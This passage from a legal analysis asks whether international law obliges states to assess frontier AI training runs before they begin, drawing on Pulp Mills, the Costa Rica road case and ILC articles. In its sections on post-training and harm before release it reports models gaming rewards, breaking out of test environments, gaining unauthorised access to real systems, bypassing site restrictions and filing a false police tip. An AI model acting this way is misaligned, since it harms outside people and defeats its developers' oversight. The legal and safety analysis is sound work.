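Both parts of this argument are open to challenge. Lawyers still debate what the precautionary principle requires, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge. The International Court of Justice took a narrower position in its climate opinion, treating precaution as part of the due diligence that states owe in preventing environmental harm. Human rights duties mainly protect people within a state's own jurisdiction, and training a model in Texas does not ordinarily bring a person in Kenya within American jurisdiction.

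The industry has a more practical objection. During the debate on a California AI safety bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, the trade group Chamber of Progress complained that the bill would force developers to engage in "speculative fiction" about machines going out of control. Critics of the precautionary principle argue that it can rule out every option, including doing nothing, because each carries some risk. Both objections are stronger against a ban than against an assessment, because an assessment is a way to find out whether the fear has any basis.

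Even if Druzin and colleagues are right, a government could comply by passing good domestic laws without telling any other state about them. Their argument therefore supports a duty to assess more than a duty to notify or consult.

### The comparison with cyber operations

Lawyers have already argued about whether environmental duties carry over to another digital field, cyber operations. In the Lieber Institute's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Cyber Operations* (2026), the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen doubts that they do. He accepts that due diligence is a common baseline, but thinks its content differs from field to field and that environmental law has developed an unusually demanding version.

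His main evidence is the Tallinn Manual 2.0, in which a group of experts set out how international law applies to cyber operations. The experts recognised no duty to prevent harmful operations or to monitor networks for them. They also set a high threshold of harm and made knowledge an absolute requirement. If the law on AI followed this pattern, a government would have to act when it learned of a dangerous model on its territory, much as Albania had to warn ships about the mines. It would not have to look for dangerous models or assess a training run in advance.

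Jensen expects some states to borrow from the climate opinion anyway. In that opinion, the Court said that a state falls short of due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", and it repeated the duty to notify and consult. Jensen warns that a duty to give notice would probably affect much of the cyber espionage that states constantly carry out, and would probably prohibit operations like Stuxnet, the malware planted in Iranian nuclear facilities.

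This warning is less persuasive for AI. A covert operation fails if the target hears about it first, but a commercial developer can still train a model after its government has told other countries. Secrecy would be a stronger objection if the model were for military use. The experts behind the Tallinn Manual also do not represent the views of all governments. Coco and Dias note that Finland, France and the Netherlands have each described due diligence in cyberspace as both a principle and an obligation.

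But Jensen is right that the Court confined its reasoning to the environment. If states have not agreed on what due diligence requires in cyberspace, an advocate cannot assume that they agree on what it requires for AI.

Outer space is a more encouraging comparison. Kuan-Wei Chen, in McGill University's *With Due Diligence*, uses the climate opinion to argue for risk assessment, notification and consultation before hazardous space activities, many of which private companies now carry out. However, the Outer Space Treaty already requires states to authorise and supervise private operators and to consult each other about potentially harmful interference. Chen can therefore use due diligence to interpret existing treaty duties, while a lawyer arguing about AI training has to use it to establish that the duties exist.

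### How a state answers for a private developer

A private company's conduct does not usually count as the state's conduct. If a developer trains a dangerous model, the state is responsible only for its own failure to take proper care, for instance by not regulating the company. The Court said in the climate opinion that due diligence is particularly relevant where private actors carry out most of the activity. It said, for example, that a state may be responsible if it fails to take the regulatory and legislative measures needed to limit private companies' emissions.

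Applied to AI, this would mean that a government needs a law requiring developers to tell it about risky training runs and to assess them before they begin. The developer could do the technical work, since it knows the model and has the staff. An official body would then need to check the assessment and have the power to delay or stop the run. The government would also have to enforce the law, because the Court said in Pulp Mills that due diligence requires "a certain level of vigilance" in enforcing the rules. Coco and Dias recommend that a trusted body independently audit AI systems even when the algorithms are proprietary.

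The government would also have to notify other states itself. It could not rely on a developer's blog post or safety report, just as Uruguay could not rely on the pulp companies' own contacts with the river commission.

These duties are harder to apply in a country where a developer needs no permission to start training. In Pulp Mills, Uruguay had to decide whether to authorise the mills, and it needed the assessment for that decision. The San Juan River projects were government works. Donoghue expressly left aside private activities not attributable to the state, although she thought much of her reasoning would apply to a state that authorises a risky project.

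The lack of a permit system is better treated as a failure of due diligence than as a defence, although a government without one could argue that it never made a decision that called for an assessment. The *Alabama* arbitrators did not accept gaps in a state's own laws as an excuse, and the Prevention Articles require prior authorisation of risky activities. The due diligence argument is strong for a factory, but for a training run it depends on whether the no-harm rule covers this kind of harm.

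### What states have done so far

Lawyers would not need analogies if states had developed a customary rule specifically about AI training. The clearest evidence of such a rule would be a government assessing a training run for its effects abroad, notifying other governments and saying that international law required it to do both. A single case would not prove a rule, but other states could copy it or protest against it.

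The law on weapons already contains a duty to assess new technology. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to review whether its use would be lawful. States in the UN talks on autonomous weapons have accepted that this applies to weapons that use AI. Many lawyers consider the duty customary, although Coco and Dias note that few states are known to have a review mechanism. The review differs from an impact assessment because it tests whether the state could lawfully use the weapon. Article 36 also does not require the state to notify anyone. It is an example of a duty to assess outside environmental law, but it would not cover a commercial model with no military purpose.

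Some governments have adopted general rules on AI. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets obligations for providers according to the level of risk. In May 2024, the Council of Europe adopted the first binding international treaty on the risks of AI. The United States issued an executive order on AI safety in 2023, which the Trump administration later revoked. Such measures count as state practice, but they would support a customary duty towards other states only if governments adopted them because they believed customary law required them. Governments may instead have adopted them to protect their own consumers or workers.

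Burnham's announcement of November 2026 is useful evidence of what one worried government thinks the law requires. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027 and wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Under one of its four proposed guardrails, developers would be open about what they know and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public learn about the risks. The Prime Minister's Office presented this as something for states to agree on and mentioned no existing legal duty. For now, the prime minister has asked companies to be transparent.

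Britain's announcement is weak evidence against an existing duty to share this information. A sceptic could reasonably infer that Britain does not believe other states already owe it the information, but states often put existing custom into a new agreement to add details and deadlines, and a press release is not a legal opinion. The guardrail also concerns what developers disclose to governments and the public, while the customary duties concern what one state tells another. The announcement is not evidence for an existing duty either, because Britain asked for disclosure without claiming a legal right to it.

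Even if the compact is not binding, it could affect the law later. As Chen notes, the Court takes international standards into account when deciding what due diligence requires. The AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. If many states adopted those standards, a court could use them to judge whether a government had taken proper care over a training run.

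Agreement within the G20 may be difficult, since its latest text on the subject, *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), opens with productivity, competitiveness and scientific progress. But a government could start building a custom without the G20's agreement by notifying another state of a planned training run and stating that international law requires the notice.

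## How risky must a training run be before an assessment is due?

No court has quantified the threshold. The 2015 test depends on a risk of significant harm, but the judges did not define how probable or severe that harm must be. In a separate opinion, Judge Dalveer Bhandari complained that international law gives almost no guidance on when a state needs an assessment (International Court of Justice, 2015). Article 2 of the ILC Prevention Articles comes closest to a definition.

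### Probability and magnitude

Under Article 2, a "risk of causing significant transboundary harm" includes a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. The International Law Commission deliberately defined the whole phrase instead of defining "risk" and "harm" separately. The definition is based on the combined effect of an accident's likelihood and the damage it would do, an idea the Commission took from a 1990 UN code on accidental pollution of shared rivers and lakes. The Commission saw the two cases as parts of a spectrum and excluded activities with only a very low probability of harm that is significant but not disastrous.

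"Significant" is a fairly low bar. The harm must be more than detectable, but it need not be serious or substantial. It must also be measurable by factual and objective standards, although the Commission accepted that people may come to consider a loss significant even if they once ignored it.

The International Court of Justice took the same approach in its climate opinion, saying that the existence of a risk depends on the probability and severity of harm together, among other factors. States must include an activity's possible long-term risks. Probability and severity also determine how careful a state must be once the duty applies.

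The Institute of International Law's 2025 resolution, *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction*, repeats the Commission's definition almost word for word, including the part that covers a low probability of disaster. The Institute is a private association of lawyers and cannot bind states. It also meant the resolution partly to develop the law, and limited it to the environment of the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace. For AI, the resolution is useful mainly as evidence that leading international lawyers still think a small chance of disaster can trigger these duties.

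### A worked example

Neither the Commission nor the Court has said how to combine probability and magnitude. The simplest method is to multiply them, which gives the expected harm:

expected harm = probability × size of the harm

The table applies this to four imaginary training runs. All the numbers are invented.

| Training run | Probability | Harm in other states | Expected harm | Result under Article 2 |
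|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely, modest harm | 80% | $50 million | $40 million | Assessment due if $50 million is "significant" |
| Unlikely disaster | 1 in 10,000 | $1 trillion | $100 million | Assessment due |
| Unlikely, modest harm | 1 in 10,000 | $50 million | $5,000 | No assessment due |
| Extremely unlikely disaster | 1 in 100 million | $1 trillion | $10,000 | Unclear |

Suppose one training run is likely to produce a model that helps criminals disable hospital computers abroad, causing modest harm, and another has a very small chance of leading to an engineered epidemic. The epidemic will almost certainly never happen, but its expected harm is more than twice that of the hospital attacks. A government that looked only at the most likely outcome would assess the wrong run first. Both runs probably need an assessment, since $50 million of damage to hospitals is well above "detectable",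 but the case for assessing the first run is weaker if the losses are spread thinly over many countries.

It is unclear whether the formula covers the extremely unlikely disaster. Article 2 sets no lower limit on the probability of a disaster, so read literally it covers one with a 1 in 100 million chance of happening. But the expected harm is only $10,000, close to that of the unlikely, modest harm that the Commission excluded. The Commission also wanted to avoid imposing duties on virtually every activity, and people can imagine a disaster from almost any new technology. A court would probably set a lower limit, but nobody knows what it would be.

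The law is similarly unsettled for risks in the middle of the range. A 1 in 100 chance of $1 billion in damage has an expected harm of $10 million, and no legal authority establishes whether that is enough to require an assessment.

Some harms may not belong in the calculation. The Commission required a physical link between the activity and the harm. In its example of a weapons stockpile, the risk that the explosives blow up by accident counts, but the risk of war does not, because storing weapons does not by itself mean that anyone will use them. By this reasoning, a government could leave out the hospital attacks, because they depend on criminals deciding to misuse the model. It would be harder to leave out damage that a model caused by acting outside its developer's control. The Corfu Channel case is a reason not to rely too heavily on this distinction, since Albania had to warn ships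 about the mines even though the court did not find that Albania had laid them.

### How much evidence is enough?

Applying the formula requires an estimate of the probability. Engineers may have decades of records from similar plants to estimate the probability of a pollution accident, but there are no such records for a disaster that has never happened. A government therefore needs to know how much evidence obliges it to act.

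In the road case, the International Court of Justice asked for an "objective evaluation" of the risk. Under the Commission's objective standard, a risk exists if a properly informed observer saw it or ought to have seen it, even if the people running the activity did not. But later harm does not prove that there was a risk at the start. If outside researchers had published good evidence that a planned model could be dangerous, a government could not rely on the developer's more optimistic view. The government would have a good defence if the danger came from an ability that no informed person could have foreseen.

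The Institute's resolution sets a lower threshold. Under Article 5, a state must ensure an assessment whenever there are "plausible indications" that an activity may cause harm, so the duty begins before anyone has established that the risk is real.

The phrase "plausible indications of potential risks" comes from ITLOS's *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an opinion on companies that mine the deep seabed with a state's sponsorship. The tribunal's seabed chamber held that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards risks that are plausibly indicated, even where the scientific evidence is insufficient. The International Court of Justice later held the same in its climate opinion.

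Both tribunals said that a state must not disregard plausible indications of risk, a duty it could meet by making a proper preliminary check. Neither said that such indications always require a full impact assessment, but the Institute's resolution does. Brunnée, in *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, connects the Court's use of "plausible indications" with threats of serious or irreversible harm, which would leave the ordinary standard in place for lesser dangers. Brunnée was one of the resolution's two rapporteurs, so her commentary is not independent support for it, but her reading of the Court is narrower than the resolution's trigger.

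The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires its parties to assess planned activities, as far as practicable, when they have "reasonable grounds for believing" that the activities may cause substantial pollution or significant and harmful changes to the marine environment. This standard seems to call for somewhat more than a plausible indication, but far less than proof.

The International Court of Justice (2010) recorded that Uruguay argued for a higher threshold in Pulp Mills, under which a state need not assess "remote or purely speculative risks". The argument concerned what the study had to cover, and the Court did not expressly answer it.

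A government could make the same argument about AI, but remote risks and speculative risks are different. A remote risk is improbable, though the evidence for it may be good, and Article 2 expressly includes such risks if the result would be disastrous. A risk is speculative if there is little evidence either way. Since the climate opinion, a state can no longer safely ignore a speculative risk if there are plausible indications of it. Uruguay's argument still works against an alleged danger with no test result, credible mechanism or experience with a similar system to support it.

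The standards are easiest to reconcile if they apply at different points. Plausible indications of risk require the government to look into a training run, and an objective evaluation of what it finds determines whether a full assessment is due. No court has put it in these terms, but this reading follows the order of the 2015 test.

### Screening a training run

The Commission did not expect states to assess every activity, and it suggested factors that could help them choose, such as a factory's energy source, its distance from the border and its use of dangerous substances. These factors are of little use for judging a training run, so a government would need other evidence, most of which the developer has before the run begins.

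The easiest item to obtain is the planned amount of computation, usually called compute. Developers must reserve chips and electricity in advance, so they know roughly how large a run will be. For many language models, a common estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

where a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. The factor of six counts the arithmetic operations that each weight needs for each token.

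Results from the developer's previous model are more informative. Testers may have measured how much that model helps a beginner with dangerous biology, whether it can break into protected computer systems, and how it behaves when it works without supervision. If it came close to dangerous capabilities and the developer is planning a much larger run with similar methods, the screening should normally lead to a full assessment. Low scores are less reassuring if the developer is changing the method or the training data.

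Developers can also make forecasts by training small models and extrapolating. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had used runs with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute to forecast the model's final error in predicting text. It also forecast performance on a set of programming problems, but said that some abilities remained hard to predict. A government cannot tell from a low error in predicting text whether a model can help make a weapon, so forecasts of dangerous abilities need wide margins.

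A government could combine this evidence roughly as the Court did when it evaluated the Costa Rican road. The Court considered the road's size, its surroundings and the hurricanes that could worsen the damage. A government would instead consider the run's compute and methods, the people and systems that will have access to the model, and the chance that someone steals the weights.

The screening can be short, but the government should keep a record of it and be ready to repeat it. Costa Rica could not produce such a record. The Commission described the duty to identify risky activities as continuing, and noted that new scientific knowledge can reveal a danger in an activity that once seemed safe. If, halfway through a run, testers discover a dangerous ability in a similar model, the original screening is out of date.

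### Compute thresholds

Several AI laws already use compute to decide which models need special attention. As of December 2026, the figures are:

| Law | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | In force |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU's threshold, 10²⁵, is ten trillion trillion, and the American figure is ten times higher. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model above its threshold has capabilities that could create "systemic risk". The two American laws use their threshold to define a frontier model, and impose their main safety obligations on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

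These thresholds would be a convenient first filter for international purposes because compute is measurable and an official can check a planned figure without seeing the model. But legislators did not set them by estimating harm in other countries, and a run above a threshold does not necessarily carry a risk of significant harm.

Compute is a weak proxy for danger because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, used about 37 billion weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula above, pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold, yet the model performed about as well as leading American models on many tests of the time. Developers can also add abilities with a comparatively small amount of later training, or let a finished model use more computation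 on each answer, which the training total doesn't include.

The risk also depends on the subject matter. A small model trained on biological data may be more useful for designing a pathogen than a much larger one that writes advertisements. EU law allows for such cases. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a provider can argue that a model above it poses none.

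The International Law Commission anticipated this difficulty in 2001, when it decided against attaching a list of dangerous activities to its articles. It expected any list to be incomplete and soon outdated as technology changed, and it thought risk depends mostly on how and where people carry out an activity. A government could therefore use a compute threshold to decide which runs to screen automatically, but it should also screen a smaller run if there are plausible signs of danger.

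### When experts disagree

Experts disagree widely about the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a tournament in which AI specialists and forecasters with strong track records debated the question for months in 2022. The specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the forecasters' was 0.38 per cent. The debate did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

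Sceptics point out that many difficult steps separate a model's advice from a working weapon, that governments and companies can improve their defences, and that some warnings about earlier models proved exaggerated. Those who are more worried answer that models' abilities are improving quickly, that tests can miss these abilities, and that the lack of disasters so far is weak evidence about systems more capable than any before.

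The forecasts are several years old and concern AI as a whole, so they are weak evidence about the risk of any single run. If developers carry out 1,000 frontier runs by 2100 and each carries the same risk, the specialists' figure implies a risk of about 30 in a million per run, and the forecasters' figure about 4 in a million. In practice, a few runs probably carry most of the risk, and screening is meant to find them.

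This disagreement does little to weaken the duty to screen. That duty applies to any activity with the potential to adversely affect another state, and a government cannot easily deny that potential when well-informed people take it seriously. Uncertainty about who is right is also a reason to investigate, because the Court said in its climate opinion that states must actively seek the scientific information they need to judge the probability and seriousness of harm.

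Druzin and colleagues support an early check on different grounds. They argue that the human rights duty to protect life covers threats from AI, including loss of control over a system, as early as the design phase, and that the duty extends to people in other states. They rely partly on what the Inter-American Court of Human Rights said about environmental damage, so the application to AI is their own.

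The disagreement matters more for the duty to make a full assessment, because that duty depends on an objective finding that there is a risk of significant harm, and properly informed observers may give probabilities that differ by a factor of ten or more. General concern about AI probably does not oblige a government to assess every frontier run in full. If the previous model performed poorly on tests of dangerous abilities and the new run modestly extends it, a government could reasonably stop after screening and record why.

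Stopping there would be much harder to defend if the previous model had come close to giving a beginner effective help with a biological weapon. The government would then have evidence about this particular line of models, which a sceptic could not rebut with general doubts about AI catastrophe.

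## Which stage of AI development is the project to be assessed?

An impact assessment has to come before a project begins, but the development of an AI model could be said to begin at several stages. A company builds or rents a data centre, pre-trains a model, post-trains it, uses it internally and perhaps releases it. If the release is the project, a government can wait until testers have examined the finished model, but if the project is pre-training, it needs an assessment of a model that does not exist yet. No court has had to choose between these stages, but the International Court of Justice has ruled on when a project starts and what it includes.

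### What the Court counts as one project

In Pulp Mills, Uruguay accepted that it could not build the Botnia mill while it was negotiating with Argentina, but argued that it could do preparatory work, including work on the mill's foundations. Argentina replied that work on the foundations, the chimney and the port was not merely preliminary. The International Court of Justice agreed with Argentina that there was no exception for preliminary work, because such work was an integral part of building the mills.

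The Court also declined to require a separate referral for every part of a project. In September 2006, Uruguay authorised the Botnia mill to take water from the river, and Argentina complained that Uruguay should have referred this to the joint commission. The Court answered that taking water was part of putting the mill into operation and needed no separate referral. The mill's port did need one, as both countries agreed.

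These rulings interpret the 1975 river treaty, so they apply to AI only by analogy. The road judgment of 2015 is better authority because it applied customary law. The International Court of Justice evaluated the road as a whole, although Costa Rica had built parts of it on existing tracks. It explained that Costa Rica's late studies did not count because a state must assess a project beforehand, so that its design and execution can minimise the risk. The state must then monitor the effects throughout the project's life where necessary. Costa Rica also needed a new assessment for any further works that carried a risk of significant harm.

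By this reasoning, pre-training and post-training are one project. The developer plans them together, and a pre-trained model has little commercial use until it is post-trained, just as a mill's foundations have little use without the mill. A government therefore could not treat pre-training as mere preparation and leave it unassessed.

Internal use and release are harder to classify. A developer trains a model in order to use or sell it, so these stages resemble the operation of the mill, which an assessment of the mill obviously had to cover. But a company may decide on a release only after seeing the trained model, and such a release is more like the further works on the road. A government could then argue that training endangers nobody abroad and that its duty begins at release. Whether this argument works depends on what can go wrong at each stage.

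### Why a data centre permit is not enough

Planning authorities can study a data centre's use of water and electricity before construction, because that use depends on the site's size and location. They usually know nothing about the models that companies will train there, and the data centre's developer may not know either. A company can also train a model in rented space or spread the training over several sites.

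A permit for the building therefore does not count as an assessment of the model. The permit would still be needed if the model were assessed, since training a harmless model can still use a lot of water.

Building a data centre is probably not preliminary work for a training run. The foundations at Fray Bentos were useful only for a pulp mill, whereas a data centre can also run weather forecasts or store hospital records. The analogy is stronger if a company builds the site specifically for its own frontier runs, just as Botnia's port was built for the exclusive use of its mill. In that case, the government should start screening the planned runs when it considers the permit for the site. It can still require strong physical security at that point, and once a company has spent billions of dollars on a site, it will be reluctant to leave it idle.

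### What a developer can still change during training

During pre-training, a model usually has no tools and no users, so it can do little damage outside the company. The main danger is that someone steals the weights. Before the run, the developer has only the screening evidence but can still change nearly everything. It can leave hazardous biology out of the training data, improve its security, or cancel the run.

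Post-training carries more risk because the model starts to act. In reinforcement learning, a common method, the model attempts practice tasks, often with software tools, and the training procedure rewards success. The model can learn to cheat if cheating earns the reward. The developer can now test the model directly and can still undo some of what it has learned.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives several examples. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, noticed that a model called Mythos Preview was gaming its rewards. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier saved copy. In April it froze changes to its practice tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. In the summer it paused the riskier tasks for several weeks after its models had broken into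 real computer systems. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI have both taken steps such as slowing releases or pausing some training, but that neither is stopping.

A developer can thus return to an earlier point in training, which Costa Rica could not do with a half-built road. This makes it useful to assess a model again during the run, but the first assessment is still needed because the choice of practice tasks affects how dangerous the model becomes. Anthropic tested this by training a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. None of the publicly available models that Anthropic tested in the same simulations misbehaved as much.

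### Harm before release

Models can affect outsiders before release. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes how several Anthropic models, including one for internal research, gained unauthorised access to real systems during pre-deployment testing. The test environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

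Anthropic disclosed three such incidents in July 2026 and a fourth in September. The fourth had occurred in January and involved an early version of the model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first searched about 141,000 records of its tests but missed the set that contained this incident, which it found only after assembling more records in August. A government that relied on the company for information would not have learned of the incident for more than half a year.

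In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described a wider group of cases from its tests and its own use of Claude. In these cases, models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins and said they had minimal impact.

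In one of the October cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July. The police did not know about it until Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), and the website had marked the tip as spam. Haiku 4.5 was already on sale, so the case shows that a company's own tests can affect outsiders, but not that harm came before release. The January and July incidents are better evidence of harm before release.

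None of these incidents comes close to proving significant harm to another state, but they show how such harm could happen. A model with stronger hacking skills could do serious damage through the same kind of faulty test environment. If a government waited until release to order an assessment, the study might describe damage that had already occurred, as Costa Rica's studies did.

Testing can also take place outside the developer's country. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a test of Claude Mythos 5 by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute deliberately gave the model internet access, and in 9 of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. The International Court of Justice placed the duty to assess on the state that pursues the activity. If the duty covers AI, Britain would have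 had to assess the risks of its own test, even though an American company trained the model.

By the time a company uses a model widely in its own work, it should have good test results and can still restrict the model's tools or switch the model off. Release exposes the model to far more people, some of whom will look for harmful uses that the testers missed. Nobody can recall published weights, so publishing them needs its own prior assessment, even if the government has already assessed the training.

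### Would an early assessment be empty?

The main objection to assessing a run before pre-training is that nobody can know what the model will be able to do. Engineers can specify what a pulp mill will discharge, whereas a developer learns many of a model's abilities by training it. For example, Anthropic did not detect until late in training that an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, tended to cheat on its tasks. An assessment before the run might contain little more than a compute figure and some guesses. It could do harm if a government used it to reassure its neighbours.

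Uruguay made a similar argument in Pulp Mills about the lack of early information, and the Court answered that the full study could follow later. That answer is only partly helpful for AI, because Uruguay still needed the study before it approved the mill, and a developer cannot fully study a model before training it.

The objection is right that an early assessment will be incomplete, but it can still cover some of the most useful precautions, because these do not depend on the model's exact abilities. Before the model exists, an inspector can check whether a test environment is connected to the internet. Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on the configuration of that environment as its only layer of defence, a weakness that an early assessment could have found. The developer can also decide in advance which test results would make it stop.

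The objection is stronger for a model that differs greatly from its predecessors, which is a reason to test it more often during training. The government should also state in the first assessment what it does not know.

### When existing laws take effect

Lawmakers have chosen different points in a model's life for developers to report to them:

| Law | What the developer must do | When |
|---|---|---|
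| EU AI Act | Notify the European Commission that a model meets the threshold for systemic risk | Within two weeks of meeting it, or of knowing that the model will meet it |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a transparency report on a new or substantially modified frontier model | Before release or at the same time |
| California's SB 53 | Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use (large developers only) | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |

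The European notice comes earliest, often before training starts, because developers know a run's planned compute in advance. But in the notice the developer only informs the Commission that a large model is coming. The notice is not an assessment of harm, and the developer can begin training without the Commission's approval.

California's transparency report can come as late as the day of release, after months of testing and internal use. The summaries on internal use partly fill this gap, and they are a rare case of the law recognizing that a model can be dangerous before the public has access to it. However, a company can send a summary after the internal use has begun.

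A government that relied only on these laws would probably not satisfy the customary duty, if that duty covers AI. It could combine the EU's better timing with California's more useful information about risk by asking for a risk assessment when the developer first knows that a run will cross the threshold.

### Assessing a model in stages

A staged assessment would deal with much of the uncertainty. The government would require an assessment before pre-training and have the developer update it at fixed checkpoints:

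1. **Before pre-training**, the developer assesses the planned run, using results from earlier models, and sets the conditions for stopping it.
2. **Before post-training**, it tests the pre-trained model and reconsiders the planned practice tasks.
3. **Before wide internal use**, it tests how the model behaves with tools and decides which systems the model may reach.
4. **Before release**, it considers misuse by the public, with a separate decision on whether to publish the weights.
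5. **After release**, it monitors the model and reopens the assessment if new dangers appear.

This scheme fits the Court's rulings if the first assessment is serious. The Court described the duty to assess as continuous, so a state may add to a study as it learns more. But it may not put off evaluating the risk until work is under way. If the first stage were only a short form and the real analysis began after pre-training, the state would be in much the same position as Costa Rica. A good test is whether the first assessment could still change the plan for the run.

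One weakness in the scheme is that testers need to run a model to find out what it can do, and the break-ins of 2026 happened during such tests. The tests are therefore part of the risky activity, and each checkpoint has to cover how the developer will carry out the next round safely. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to have a monitor end any run that goes beyond its limits. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Monitoring should lead to changes like these, although here they came after the harm.

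The checkpoints would also be hard to schedule, because the stages overlap. A government could instead tie them to events, such as a model first getting internet access. Each checkpoint would take up the developer's time, so a government would want fewer of them for a run that modestly extends a well-understood model.

### Fine-tuning in other countries

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually for a narrower purpose and with a tiny fraction of the original compute. Suppose a company in one country publishes a model's weights. A group in a second country fine-tunes the model to remove its refusals and make it better at hacking, then uses it to attack a third country.

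Under the Court's approach, the second country is responsible for assessing the fine-tuning because it takes place there. That country's government may never learn of the fine-tuning, since the group may need only a few chips for a few days. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and most fine-tuning uses far less.

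The country where the company published the weights is in a better position to act, but only before publication. Its assessment should cover the modifications other people are likely to make, including attempts to remove the safeguards. The government could object that it is not responsible for what strangers abroad decide to do, and the International Law Commission's example of the weapons stockpile gives this some support. But people remove safeguards from published models often enough that a properly informed government should expect it.

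If the company instead lets customers fine-tune the model on its own servers, it can screen their training data and test the results. Its government can require these checks even when the customers are abroad, because the company is still within the government's jurisdiction.

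## How much of the assessment's content is left to each state's own law?

International law leaves most of the content of an impact assessment to the state that must carry it out. In paragraph 205 of Pulp Mills, the International Court of Justice held that general international law does not specify an assessment's scope or content. Each state decides what an assessment must cover, either in its legislation or when it authorises the project. The state must consider the project's nature and size, the harm it is likely to cause and the need for due diligence.

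A government that had to assess a frontier training run could therefore write its own rules or rely on an AI law it already had. How much freedom this gives depends on what the Court meant by leaving the assessment's content to states. The best guide to its meaning is the arguments it rejected in Pulp Mills.

### What Argentina asked for

Argentina said that Uruguay's assessment of the Botnia mill was inadequate because it did not cover all the potential impacts, compare alternative sites or properly involve nearby residents. Argentina relied on the Espoo Convention and on guidelines that the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) adopted in 1987. Uruguay replied that an assessment is a national procedure and that international law required it to cover only possible harm to the people, property and environment of other states.

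The Court largely accepted Uruguay's position. Neither country had joined the Espoo Convention, and the UNEP guidelines were not binding, although the river treaty obliged both countries to take such guidelines into account. The Court added that the guidelines recommend only that the level of detail match the likely effects, and do not indicate an assessment's minimum components.

This last statement is hard to reconcile with the guidelines. Their fourth principle lists eight things that an assessment should contain at a minimum, and the Court quoted one of them, a description of practical alternatives "as appropriate", five paragraphs later. The list would not have bound Uruguay, but it gave the Court more material for a minimum standard than paragraph 205 suggests.

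Argentina's complaint about alternative sites failed mainly on the facts. A 2006 study for the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank body that helped pay for the mill, showed that Botnia had compared four sites in 2003. The company rejected one because it had little fresh water and was an important bird habitat, another because it was close to homes and cultural sites, and a third because the river ran too low in the dry season. The Court therefore did not have to decide whether a state may ignore alternatives altogether.

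The complaint about consultation failed on the law as well. Both countries agreed that an assessment should include consulting the people affected, but the Court found no legal duty to do so in the texts Argentina cited. It also found that Uruguay had consulted them. People from both sides of the river attended a public hearing in December 2004 and handed in 138 documents with questions or concerns. Payne (2010), in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*, found the legal ruling somewhat surprising, since modern environmental treaties emphasize public consultation so strongly. However, the Court considered only the texts in front of it and did not rule out such a duty under custom.

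The judges were also reluctant to choose between scientific methods. Argentina had built a three-dimensional model of the river's flow, using about a year of sonar readings, while Botnia's assessment used a simpler two-dimensional one. The Court saw no need to decide which was better, because the joint river commission had already set limits on water quality and Argentina had not shown that the mill exceeded them. A court that had to compare two ways of testing an AI model for dangerous abilities would have no agreed international limits to apply instead.

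### What a state cannot decide for itself

A state cannot use its own law to decide whether to make an assessment at all. For this reason, Costa Rica's emergency decree did not excuse it from the duty to assess in the road case. The International Court of Justice explained in paragraph 157 of its 2015 judgment that the freedom it had recognised in Pulp Mills concerns only the content of an assessment. A government therefore could not escape the duty by exempting AI developers from its impact assessment law.

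States are not entirely free to decide what an assessment contains. The 2015 judgment repeats the passage from Pulp Mills but first adds that the content should depend on the specific circumstances of each case. Donoghue took this to mean that the Court had not left the matter to national law. In her view, states may vary how they carry out an assessment as long as they exercise due diligence in preventing harm.

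Dugard tried to draw the line more exactly. He would let each state choose the responsible authority, format, timetable and procedure. But he thought some elements are part of the idea of an impact assessment, and he took them from the International Law Commission's commentary. The assessment has to connect the risk to the harm that could follow and evaluate possible cross-border effects, including those on people and property in other states and on the environment. A state can breach the duty by making an assessment without enough care, as well as by making none.

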